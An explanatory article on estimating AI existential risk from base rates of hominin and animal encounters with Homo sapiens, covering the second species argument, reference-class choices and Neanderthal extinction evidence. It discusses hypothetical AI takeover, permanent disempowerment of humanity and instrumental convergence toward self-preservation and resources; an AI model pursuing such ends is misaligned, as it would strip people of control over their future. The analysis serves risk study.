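# Estimating AI risk by counting what happened to the hominins and animals that met Homo sapiens

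## The argument from more intelligent species and what a base rate would add

One argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous compares it to humans, the most cognitively capable species on Earth. Many of the species that once shared the planet with humans have died out or survive at human discretion, and humanity may end up in a similar position if AI systems come to surpass people as people surpass other animals. Some writers count the species that met a more capable one and use the fraction that fared badly as a starting probability that humans would fare badly with AI. Much of this counting concerns the hominins, the members of the human lineage since its split from that of chimpanzees, of which *Homo sapiens* is the only one still alive. The fractions range from about 1 in 18 to about 100 per cent.

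### The argument without numbers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that humans owe their dominant position to their brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, he argued, and humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) recounts that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise by pure chance, about 10 million years ago, to the lineage that became human, and that this lineage later pushed the ancestors' other descendants to the margins.

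Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the reasoning as premises in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) (2024). The page also collects other wordings, including Russell's. They start by claiming that humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. They infer that the arrival of another "species" with still better abilities would take control of the future away from humans and destroy most of what the future could have been worth. They then claim that AI will be that species. This version predicts a loss of control, which can happen without extinction: gorillas have lost control of their future but are still alive, while the Neanderthals, whom Bostrom has also used as an example, are extinct.

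In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues from the single premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it as an intuition pump when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. A reader who accepts the argument has a reason for concern but can't tell from it whether the risk is closer to 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

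Critics have mostly attacked the link between intelligence and dominance. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but don't clearly dominate them. Carlsmith made a similar point about chimpanzees and mice in an earlier report, which Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) quotes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, an attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from historical frequencies. Another objection AI Impacts lists is that human power may owe little to the individual brain and come instead from culture, the ability to communicate and to store what earlier generations learned. That would change the explanation of human dominance more than it would reduce concern about AI, since software can also store and share what it learns.

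*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points to extinctions of more intelligent species caused by less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The example shows that a species can destroy others without intelligence, but it leaves open whether intelligence makes a species more destructive. Richards and colleagues also write that they know of no case, apart from humans, in which a species drove a less intelligent one to extinction. Any count of such cases would therefore consist of many extinctions caused by a single species, *Homo sapiens*.

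Richards and colleagues also doubt that the causes of past extinctions apply to AI. When one species has eliminated another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. Present AI does none of these, because people supply its energy, chips and raw materials. They grant that fully automating those supply chains would change this. Freitas-Groff considers a similar objection but sets it aside, arguing that predation, disease and over-harvesting all follow one pattern, in which a species expands into an ecosystem and uses it without regard to its neighbours. The disagreement is over how much a past case can differ from AI in its mechanism and still be evidence. Anyone who uses the species record to estimate AI risk numerically has to agree at least partly with Freitas-Groff.

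### Reference classes and base rates

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as a starting probability for a new case. A car buyer, for example, might want to know how likely a newly released model is to be recalled. She looks up the last 200 models released and finds that manufacturers recalled 60 of them within five years (the figures are invented). If each model is a trial and each recall is a loss, the base rate is losses divided by trials, which is 60/200, or 30 per cent. She can use this figure before she knows anything specific about the new car.

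She has also made two choices. If she had looked only at electric cars, she might have found 20 models and 12 recalls, which is 60 per cent. If she had counted only recalls for defects that could kill someone, perhaps 10 of the original 200 models would have qualified, which is 5 per cent. The division is easy in each case, but she has to decide which cars the new one most resembles and which outcome she is worried about.

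In the species version, the newcomer is a more capable species that arrives somewhere, and an incumbent is a species already living there. Each incumbent's encounter with the newcomer counts as a trial. The incumbent loses if it goes extinct or meets some other bad end, which whoever is counting has to specify. AI is then treated as the newcomer and humanity as the incumbent.

The case for starting from a base rate comes from research on judgement. Psychologists distinguish an inside view, which reasons from the details of the case, from an outside view, which asks how similar cases turned out. Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who held that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both methods with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that the best forecasters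 typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which uses species extinctions as one of its two reference classes, Jacob Steinhardt argues that looking at events that actually happened helps guard against being swayed by a good story. None of this work tested, or could have tested, forecasts about superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff claims only that a method with a good record on resolved questions is a sensible place to begin on an unresolved one.

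He adds a reason specific to AI risk, which is that many arguments about it concern intelligence in general. The thesis of instrumental convergence, for example, holds that intelligent agents with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. If that is true of machines, it should also be true of intelligent animals, so the fate of species that lived alongside intelligent animals is a loose test of the thesis.

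Rates from the species record can then be adjusted up or down for AI. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because absolute intelligence may matter as well as the gap in intelligence between the newcomer and the existing species, particularly if AI can improve itself. A reason to adjust them down is that humans may get to design AI, whereas mammoths and Neanderthals had no part in designing Homo sapiens. Bostrom and Carlsmith also mention this advantage.

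### What the number would be a probability of

In every past case the newcomer had already arrived. The species record therefore holds no information on whether anyone will build AI more capable than humans, or when. A base rate drawn from it estimates a conditional probability, the chance that humanity suffers the loss given that such AI exists. To get the overall chance of a loss from AI, a forecaster has to supply another number:

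P(loss from AI) = P(such AI exists) × P(loss | such AI exists)

Suppose she thinks it 80 per cent likely that someone builds such AI this century and uses the unadjusted base rate as her estimate of the second factor. A base rate of 1 in 18, about 5.6 per cent, gives an overall probability of about 4.4 per cent, while a base rate of 100 per cent gives 80 per cent. A sceptic who expects AI to stall should lower the first factor, not the base rate.

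Published figures do not always make clear whether they are conditional on superhuman AI arriving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, conditional on AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. The species estimate has the same conditional form, so comparing it with the survey answer is reasonable as long as both refer to the same kind of loss. The same paper quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", but the quotation alone does not show whether he was assuming that superhuman AI arrives, so comparing his figure with a species base rate requires a guess about what he meant.

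### Two counts of the past

The best-known count comes from Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), which used it to rebut the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander wondered whether Cowen was calm because he assumed a low base rate. One could say, he wrote, that not one of the hundred major inventions since farming began has wiped people out, which puts the base rate at about 0 per cent. He then offered a rival count, in which a sapient species has about a dozen times produced a more intelligent successor, as *Australopithecus* did *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* did *Homo erectus*, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate is "about 100%".

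Alexander did not believe the 100 per cent figure. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent, and compared the two counts to show that a person can find a base rate for either conclusion. Members of the online forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Alexander thought that reasoning from base rates is as hard as reasoning about AI in any other way, because you have to argue that one class is better than another, and Cowen had not done so. Alexander's dozen successions would also need a good deal of argument, because an ancestor may have evolved into its descendant without ever meeting it.

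A commenter on the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* seriously proposed much the same tally, counting "maybe a dozen or so" human-like species over the past several million years, all now extinct except ours. The commenter concluded that if AI became ecologically competitive with humans, they would probably go extinct like *Ardipithecus* and *Paranthropus*.

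Freitas-Groff came to a much lower figure. A reader had suggested to him that humans facing AI would be less like mammoths or lions facing humans than like the other human species when *Homo sapiens* appeared, because the ecological niches would be closer and the competition for resources stiffer. In a comment under the forum version of his report, he replied that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo* had gone extinct because of *Homo sapiens*, counting only species that died off and not those that disappeared by interbreeding. One in 18 is about 5.6 per cent, roughly a twentieth of the rate Alexander had used to illustrate a fallacy. Freitas-Groff thought the evidence was too unclear for a number to add anything, and he left this one out of his estimate.

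Freitas-Groff does not think reference class tennis makes the exercise worthless. He argues that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of rates across the plausible ones helps show what range is reasonable. Listing the classes also shows what a high or low estimate depends on. In his own collection, giving more weight to what humans did to other animals should make a person more worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, complains that people invoke the outside view to shut a conversation down, and Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should open one. These replies are fair, but they work only if people can agree on which classes are plausible, and they have not agreed on what happened to each hominin species or why.

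*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) measures a lineage's success by how long it lasts, and so draws a different lesson from the record. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions have not favoured cognitively sophisticated species. Klotz concludes that general intelligence may be a liability to the species that has it, one that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit. This conclusion concerns how long the newcomer survives and does not directly address what happens to the incumbents in the meantime, which is the subject of the second species argument. However, the horseshoe crab is also an incumbent, and a count of every animal that has lived alongside humans would include it as a survivor.

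## Deciding what counts as a trial and what counts as a loss

Alexander and Freitas-Groff both counted extinct relatives of *Homo sapiens* and got very different rates. Anyone who makes such a count has to decide what a single case is, which cases to include, which outcomes are losses, and when to attribute a loss to the newcomer. It is best to fix these rules before looking at the outcomes, because someone who already knows which species died out can choose rules that give almost any rate.

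### The unit of the count

Suppose a capable animal spreads to three islands. Species P lives on all three islands, species Q on two and species R on one. P dies out on two islands and survives on the third, Q dies out on both of its islands, and R survives.

If each incumbent species is a trial, there are three trials and one loss, species Q, which gives a loss rate of 33 per cent. If each meeting between the newcomer and a local population is a trial, there are six trials and four losses, or 67 per cent. If the newcomer is the trial, there is one trial, and the rate is 100 per cent because the newcomer exterminated at least one species.

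Humanity is a single species, so the rate per incumbent species best fits the question about AI. The rate per meeting would suit a future in which people lose some regions and keep others, as P did, but AI that spreads through computer networks might reach every region. The rate per newcomer is the chance that a newcomer destroys at least one species, which can be high even when each incumbent is fairly safe.

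*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses two of these units. Freitas-Groff first counts by incumbent species, using an estimate that half of all megafauna species (large animals, often defined as those above about 44 kg) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. He then counts by intelligent newcomer, averaging the human toll with that of the other apes or primates, which to his knowledge have exterminated no species. This gives a much lower rate from the same facts about the megafauna.

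The choice of unit also affects the hominin count. *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* places hominins earlier than *Homo sapiens* on at least two islands between Asia and Australia, Flores and Sulawesi. A count of species would include the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* of Flores once. A count of meetings would add the Sulawesi population if *Homo sapiens* met it, without anyone having to decide which species it belonged to. But Neanderthals lived across much of Europe and western Asia, so a count of meetings could treat them as one trial or dozens, depending on how finely someone divides the map.

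### Which encounters to admit

A species that died out before *Homo sapiens* appeared can't have lost to it, so a count needs some evidence of contact. Overlapping dates are not enough. *An initial report of circa 241,000- to 335,000-year-old rock engravings* (Berger, Hawks and colleagues, 2025) links engravings in a South African cave system to *Homo naledi*, a small-brained hominin. The earliest known *Homo sapiens* fossils come from Morocco, at the other end of the continent, so the two species could have lived at the same time without meeting.

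A stricter rule that required physical traces of contact, such as DNA from interbreeding, would bias the count against finding extinctions without descendants. Interbreeding leaves descendants, so the rule would include incumbents that partly merged into the newcomer and exclude any that the newcomer killed off quickly.

The newcomer also has to be more capable than the incumbent. Brain size is the obvious measure for fossils, though a crude one. By that measure *Homo naledi* was clearly less capable than early *Homo sapiens*, but if it made the engravings, the gap may have been smaller than their brain sizes indicate.

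Finally, a trial requires two separate groups. If Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were one species, their meeting was more like one human population migrating into another's territory than the arrival of a new kind of being. Someone could still count it as a trial, but would then have trouble explaining why the many later meetings between human populations shouldn't count too.

### Testing Alexander's dozen

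The count in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* depends heavily on whether a trial must involve two separate groups. Alexander named two of his dozen or so successions, from *Australopithecus* (small-brained hominins that walked upright) to *Homo habilis*, and from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A species that gradually evolved into its successor has not lost to it, and Freitas-Groff rightly leaves such cases out. Each of the dozen or so therefore needs evidence that the older and newer forms lived at the same time.

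Published dates imply that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* overlapped for nearly 300,000 years. *Testing the taxonomy of Dmanisi hominin fossils through dental crown area* recounts the traditional view that *Homo erectus* began to spread from Kenya around 1.89 million years ago. In *An identity for the inscrutable Homo habilis*, Tattersall (2026) dates the fossils that researchers have assigned to *Homo habilis* to between about 2.8 and 1.6 million years ago.

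But Tattersall distrusts that range, arguing that researchers long used *Homo habilis* as a catch-all for fossils that were not obviously anything else. He accepts a smaller core centred on 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, which includes the original jaw from Olduvai in Tanzania and a partial skeleton from Ileret in Kenya. If the species ended near the close of that period, its overlap with *Homo erectus* shrinks to less than 100,000 years. The two species did at least live in the same area at some point, since Ileret is in East Turkana and *New hominin remains and revised context from the earliest Homo erectus locality* (Hammond, Mavuso and colleagues, 2021) describes an early *Homo erectus* site there.

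It is less clear that *Homo erectus* descended from *Homo habilis*. The *habilis* individual from Ileret weighed only about 31 kg and had long arms relative to its legs, while a *Homo erectus* skeleton from Kenya has broadly modern limb proportions. Tattersall doubts that *habilis* belongs in the genus *Homo* at all and rejects the idea that human evolution followed a single line. *Dental morphology in Homo habilis* likewise calls the sequence from *Australopithecus* through *habilis* and *erectus* to modern humans "overly simplistic", partly because several species lived close together.

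This work undermines Alexander's list as a chain of ancestors and successors, but it helps the broader project of counting encounters, because a neighbouring species can be displaced in a way that an ancestor cannot. *Paranthropus*, a group of hominins with large teeth and heavy jaws, is a better candidate for a trial than most of Alexander's successions. *The large mammal fossil fauna of the Cradle of Humankind, South Africa* treats skulls of both *Paranthropus robustus* and *Homo erectus* from the Drimolen site as confirmation that the two species coexisted.

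At the other extreme, some populations became *Homo sapiens*. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* describes fossils from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, and presents them as strong evidence for an African lineage ancestral to living people. If palaeontologists give these hominins their own species name, that species would be classified as extinct. But everyone alive today may descend from its members or their close relatives, so counting it as a loss to *Homo sapiens* would be a mistake.

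Alexander names only two of the dozen in his post, so readers can't tell from it how many would pass. Those that pass count as trials, but they need further evidence to count as losses, because coexistence shows only that a newcomer had the opportunity to wipe out the older form.

### How species names change the denominator

A count of species also depends on how palaeontologists draw the boundaries between them. "Splitters" give differing fossils separate species names, while "lumpers" treat the differences as variation within a species. *Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem* (Towle, 2026) recounts how researchers once proposed many genera and species for fossils that later researchers merged into *Homo erectus*. Someone who counted names before those mergers would have had more trials from fewer fossils.

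Freitas-Groff's rate of 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent, depends on how palaeontologists divide fossils into species. Researchers who measured fossil teeth from Dmanisi, a site in Georgia, propose that the fossils there represent more than one species. If that adds one species to his list and no losses, the rate becomes 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent. If palaeontologists instead split his single lost species in two, both count as losses and the rate becomes 2 in 19, or 10.5 per cent.

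His denominator is also limited to the genus *Homo*, and Towle proposes including *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* in that genus. Adding only six of the species Towle discusses, three from each, would give 1 in 24, or 4.2 per cent. Removing *habilis*, as Tattersall would, gives 1 in 17, or 5.9 per cent. A rule that admits incumbents by where and when they lived would be less affected by these revisions than one based on genus.

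Towle's reason for the proposal is also relevant to Alexander's first succession. Recent family trees that include several *Australopithecus* species place some of them closer to *Homo* or *Paranthropus* than to other *Australopithecus*. The name covers a stage of evolution and leaves out some of the group's descendants. Some members of *Australopithecus* probably died out without descendants, but others may have been our ancestors, so "the extinction of *Australopithecus*" can't be counted as one loss.

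### Whether intelligence defines the class

All these rules assume that the newcomer's intelligence caused the incumbent's problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counters that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, and AI Impacts makes a similar comparison between elephants and moths. If every meeting between a more intelligent animal and a less intelligent one counts as a trial, there are a vast number of trials and very few losses, so the base rate is close to zero.

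AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. Calculators are better at sums than any human, but they don't dominate humans. Anyone making the count therefore needs to specify which abilities the newcomer must have.

Culture is the rival explanation of human dominance on AI Impacts' list. In its support, Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On this view, a trial might start only when a group of *Homo sapiens* with enough accumulated technology reached the incumbent, so some early meetings would not count. AI could still belong to the reference class, since it could also accumulate knowledge and technology.

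The usual objection to counting the mice and moths is that chimpanzees and elephants lack the kind of intelligence that worries people about AI. Freitas-Groff thinks humans are the species that most obviously has something worth calling general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of task. If that is what matters, chimpanzees meeting mice isn't a relevant case. He still gives the other apes and primates some weight, since they are plausibly intelligent too and haven't caused extinctions.

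The reply is reasonable, but it leaves *Homo sapiens* as almost the only newcomer. Humans have language, large-scale cooperation and weapons that kill at a distance as well as general intelligence, so we can't separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of these other traits using one newcomer. This matters little if AI would share all of them, but if it would share only some, we have no second case to check.

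The incumbent's traits matter as well. Linch, the forum commenter who suggested the hominin comparison to Freitas-Groff, preferred it to the mammoth one because hominins' resource needs were closer to the newcomer's. The ecological principle of competitive exclusion would support this preference, since it holds that two species with the same needs cannot coexist. But Freitas-Groff notes that the principle appears to have little empirical support.

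Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. As John Venn saw in the nineteenth century, any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ in each. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For humanity meeting AI, the narrowest class might be technological species facing a more intelligent agent they had designed, but that class has no past members. Hominins that met *Homo sapiens* form a broader class with a handful of members, and large animals that met humans form one with many more. Widening the class adds data, but from cases less like humanity meeting AI, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle how much resemblance to give up for more data.

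Treating the base rate as only a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises on every major interpretation of probability. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) draws on his argument and says the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs. A forecaster who adopts 5.6 per cent as her own belief still has to explain why she should use that frequency rather than another.

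*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can minimise the problem across a large set of forecasts, though they cannot solve it for an individual one. Humanity's first encounter with superhuman AI is a single case, so someone predicting its outcome cannot check her choice of class against further cases, as someone predicting car recalls can with the next hundred models.

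### Which outcomes are losses

The incumbents that humans met ended up in quite different conditions, and only some resemble human extinction.

| Outcome for the incumbent | What happens | Nearest outcome for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction without descendants | The last members die and leave no offspring in any other group | Human extinction |
| Absorption | The separate group disappears through interbreeding, and some of its genes survive | No exact counterpart; a merger of people with AI is the closest |
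| Population collapse | Numbers fall steeply, but the species survives | A global catastrophe with survivors |
| Survival at the newcomer's discretion | The species lives on, but the newcomer can decide its fate | Disempowerment, which is permanent if humans can never regain control |

Imagine ten incumbents, of which two go extinct without descendants, one is absorbed, two collapse in population, four survive at the newcomer's discretion and one carries on as before. The loss rate is 20 per cent if only extinction counts as a loss, 30 per cent if absorption also counts, 50 per cent if population collapse is added, and 90 per cent if survival at the newcomer's discretion is added too.

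Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen while people are still alive. In his argument, AI first disempowers humanity permanently, and a separate premise holds that this would be an existential catastrophe. *Summary*, a condensed version of his report on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the position of disempowered humans to that of chimpanzees today and calls it "perhaps as bad as extinction". Anyone who agrees, and who wants a probability of existential catastrophe, should count some living species as losses. The great apes, for example, all still exist, but most would be losses in a count of disempowerment.

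Freitas-Groff estimates extinction and takeover separately, measuring takeover by the share of humanity's available resources that AI would control. His reference classes include governments and past technologies as well as species. Across all of them, his average estimates for 2070 are roughly 0.03 to 4 per cent for human extinction and 16 to 26 per cent for AI control of resources. He doesn't treat every takeover as a disaster, since AI control of resources could in theory increase human potential. Counting takeovers therefore overstates the risk of catastrophe unless we also estimate how many would be bad for people.

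Absorption is the hardest outcome to classify. The AI Impacts page quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that a "merge" of humans with AI was "probably our best-case scenario". He meant things like electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot, which are very different from interbreeding. It is better not to count absorption as a loss when estimating the risk that humanity will die out, because the absorbed group has living descendants. There is a good case for counting it when estimating the risk that humanity will lose control of its future, since the group no longer exists to control anything.

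### What the newcomer caused

A species that died out after a newcomer arrived may have died out for another reason, such as a change in climate or a population already too small to last. Attribution is the judgement that the newcomer caused the loss, and it is often uncertain for old extinctions. One option is to count a loss only when the newcomer probably caused it. Another is fractional scoring, which adds 0.4 to the numerator for a loss that someone judges 40 per cent likely to have been caused by the newcomer.

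Suppose five incumbents meet a newcomer and three die out. The probabilities that the newcomer caused each disappearance are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Counting every disappearance gives 3 in 5, or 60 per cent, and counting only those above 0.5 gives 1 in 5, or 20 per cent. Fractional scoring counts each disappearance by its probability, which gives 1.4 in 5, or 28 per cent. The 1.4 is the expected number of losses that the newcomer caused.

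The same adjustment would lower both published rates. Freitas-Groff's 1 in 18 includes, as a full loss, a species that only might have gone extinct because of *Homo sapiens*. Scoring that species at 0.4 lowers the rate from 5.6 to 2.2 per cent. If all of Alexander's dozen passed the test of coexistence and each scored 0.4, his rate would fall from 100 to 40 per cent.

The fraction should be the probability that the incumbent would have survived without the newcomer, which is easy to confuse with the newcomer's share of the blame. Suppose a drought halves a population and hunters then kill the rest, but the species would have survived either one alone. The hunters may deserve only half the blame, but the species would not have gone extinct without them, so the loss counts as 1.

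Researchers can estimate a newcomer's effect statistically when it has reached many places. Freitas-Groff's rough reading of 2004 work by Blackburn and colleagues on birds and introduced mammals is that each introduced mammal predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while each introduced herbivore adds nothing. This method estimates the added risk without having to decide what killed each bird species. There are too few hominin extinctions to do the same, so the fractions for hominins rest on expert judgement about each case.

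A forecaster also has to decide whether incumbents lost to other causes belong in the denominator. Suppose ten incumbents meet a newcomer. The newcomer exterminates three, a change of climate kills four soon after contact, and three survive. Counting the four as non-losses gives a rate of 3 in 10. But they died out too soon to show whether they could live alongside the newcomer, and excluding them gives 3 in 6. The second rate is closer to what the forecaster wants if she expects no other disaster to remove humanity first, though it assumes that the four would have fared like the other six.

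## The hominins that Homo sapiens met

Living people carry Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA, so *Homo sapiens* certainly met both groups. For other named hominins, contact is a guess based on when and where they lived. Neanderthals left far more bones, tools and DNA than Denisovans, so they provide most of the evidence about how such meetings went.

### How long Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped

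Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. The end date comes mainly from radiocarbon dating, which only works back to about 50,000 years ago. *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014) used dates from 40 sites between Russia and Spain to estimate that the Mousterian, a stone-tool industry that archaeologists associate with Neanderthals, had ended throughout Europe by 41,030 to 39,260 years ago. The Neanderthal dates overlap with those of the earliest *Homo sapiens* sites by 2,600 to 5,400 years. But Neanderthals disappeared earlier in some regions than in others, so the two groups may have shared any one region for a much shorter time.

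In the Associated Press' *Neanderthals and humans had 'ample time' to mix* (2014), the archaeologist Wil Roebroeks praised the dating but cautioned that it relied largely on stone tools, which nobody had conclusively tied to either species. A few sites have also given later dates. *Neandertal Demise* lists a final Mousterian layer in south-eastern Spain from about 37,400 years ago.

Excavators are unlikely to find the first or last individual of a species in a region, so the known dates tend to understate how long it lived there. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) corrects for this in France and northern Spain by using the spacing between known dates to infer how far the true beginning or end lies beyond them. From 66 radiocarbon dates, it estimates that *Homo sapiens* arrived about 42,700 to 42,300 years ago and that Neanderthals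 died out in the region about 40,900 to 40,500 years ago.

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped in this region for roughly 1,400 to 2,200 years if the end of the overlap is dated by Neanderthal bones, or 2,400 to 2,900 years if it is dated by the Châtelperronian, a later tool industry that most archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals. Djakovic and colleagues do not claim that the two groups met there. Wherever a site contains both Châtelperronian and *Homo sapiens* tools, the *Homo sapiens* layer is on top.

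*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were both in north-western Europe from around 47,000 years ago. However, radiocarbon dates on bone tools from Belgian sites suggest that the two never lived in Belgium at the same time. A count of local meetings would therefore exclude Belgium, although a count of the species that *Homo sapiens* met would still include Neanderthals.

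### What DNA shows about the meeting

Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have 1 to 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Each generation breaks inherited stretches of DNA into shorter pieces, so the length of the pieces indicates how long ago the interbreeding happened. According to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024), geneticists used this method on 300 genomes, 59 of them from people who lived between 45,000 and 2,000 years ago. Their paper, *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (2024), traces the vast majority of the Neanderthal DNA to a single period of interbreeding between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

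The present 1 to 2 per cent share of Neanderthal DNA is a poor guide to how many Neanderthals joined *Homo sapiens* groups. Many Neanderthal sequences were probably harmful to their new carriers, and natural selection removed them soon after the interbreeding. The first mixed generations would therefore have had a larger share than people do today.

Interbreeding left very uneven genetic traces in the two groups. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained genetic data from 27 late Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France and looked for signs of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. A *Homo sapiens* ancestor from the previous few hundred generations should have left several stretches of DNA longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of genetic length. The longest candidate they found was 0.41 centimorgans, which suggests much older mixing or chance resemblance.

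Geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none of the 16 had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. All 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of the 13 people had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back.

One possible explanation is that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up in *Homo sapiens* groups. If so, absorption would have helped to shrink Neanderthal groups by depriving them of future parents. But the pattern could also reflect unequal population sizes, a preference for certain mates, or poorer survival of mixed children in one of the groups. Interbreeding may also have affected only a few Neanderthal groups that geneticists haven't sampled.

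Neanderthals therefore disappeared as a separate population but still have living descendants, so they are a loss only in a count that includes absorbed populations.

### Why Neanderthals disappeared

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate physicist Axel Timmermann makes the strongest claim that *Homo sapiens* was responsible. He simulated how Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moved across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. In the model, the two groups compete for the same food and a small fraction interbreed. He could turn each process on or off and compare the result with the archaeological and genetic evidence.

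He found that abrupt swings in climate mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not drive the extinction as a whole. The model produced a realistic extinction only when he made *Homo sapiens* considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

That advantage is an input to the model, chosen because it reproduces what happened. The simulation shows that a large advantage could explain the extinction, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that *Homo sapiens* had one. It also doesn't identify the source of the advantage. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, suggests better hunting techniques, stronger resistance to disease or higher fertility. Only better hunting has an obvious connection to intelligence.

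Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without any competition. They built two population models and gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, to avoid assuming that Neanderthals were inferior. They then added inbreeding, random variation in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the difficulties animals face when few others of their kind live nearby, such as finding mates or getting enough help with hunting and childcare.

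In simplified form, the model sets the fraction of females who give birth in a year as

E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

where p₀ is the fraction who would give birth without any Allee effect, N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. The models set p₀ at 0.33, which means one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, all ten simulations ended in extinction within 10,000 years once A reached 301. Putting that into the formula gives 0.33 × 1,000 / 1,301, or about 0.25, which is one birth every four years. Recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years between births, so a modest and quite ordinary delay was enough to doom the simulated population.

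At the levels of harmful mutations found in modern humans, inbreeding put only the smallest simulated populations at risk of extinction, those that began with 50 people. Estimates of the total number of Neanderthals range from 5,000 to 70,000, so Vaesen and colleagues think inbreeding alone is unlikely to have killed them off.

Their models show that Neanderthals could have died out by themselves. It is harder to say whether they did, because nobody has measured A for Neanderthals. Genetic studies indicate that the Neanderthal population was already small about 400,000 years ago and stayed small almost until it died out. If small numbers were the whole explanation, it would be a considerable coincidence that Neanderthals lasted so long and then disappeared within a few thousand years of the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

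Vaesen and colleagues suggest that incoming groups of *Homo sapiens* may have split Neanderthal populations into smaller, more isolated pieces, which would have strengthened the Allee effects. *Homo sapiens* would then have caused the extinction without fighting Neanderthals, taking their food or being more intelligent. If Neanderthals would otherwise have survived, the extinction would still count in full as a loss to the newcomer, but it would be weak evidence about the danger of a more intelligent species.

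The genetic evidence fits this better than it fits a long decline through inbreeding. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* argues from bones at one Spanish site that inbreeding played a role. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no significant increase from early to late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations. They also sequenced in detail the genome of a 45,000-year-old Neanderthal from Goyet in Belgium, and it lacked the long identical stretches of DNA that come from mating between close relatives. Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains in Siberia did have such stretches, so inbreeding may have been a problem mainly at the eastern edge of their range.

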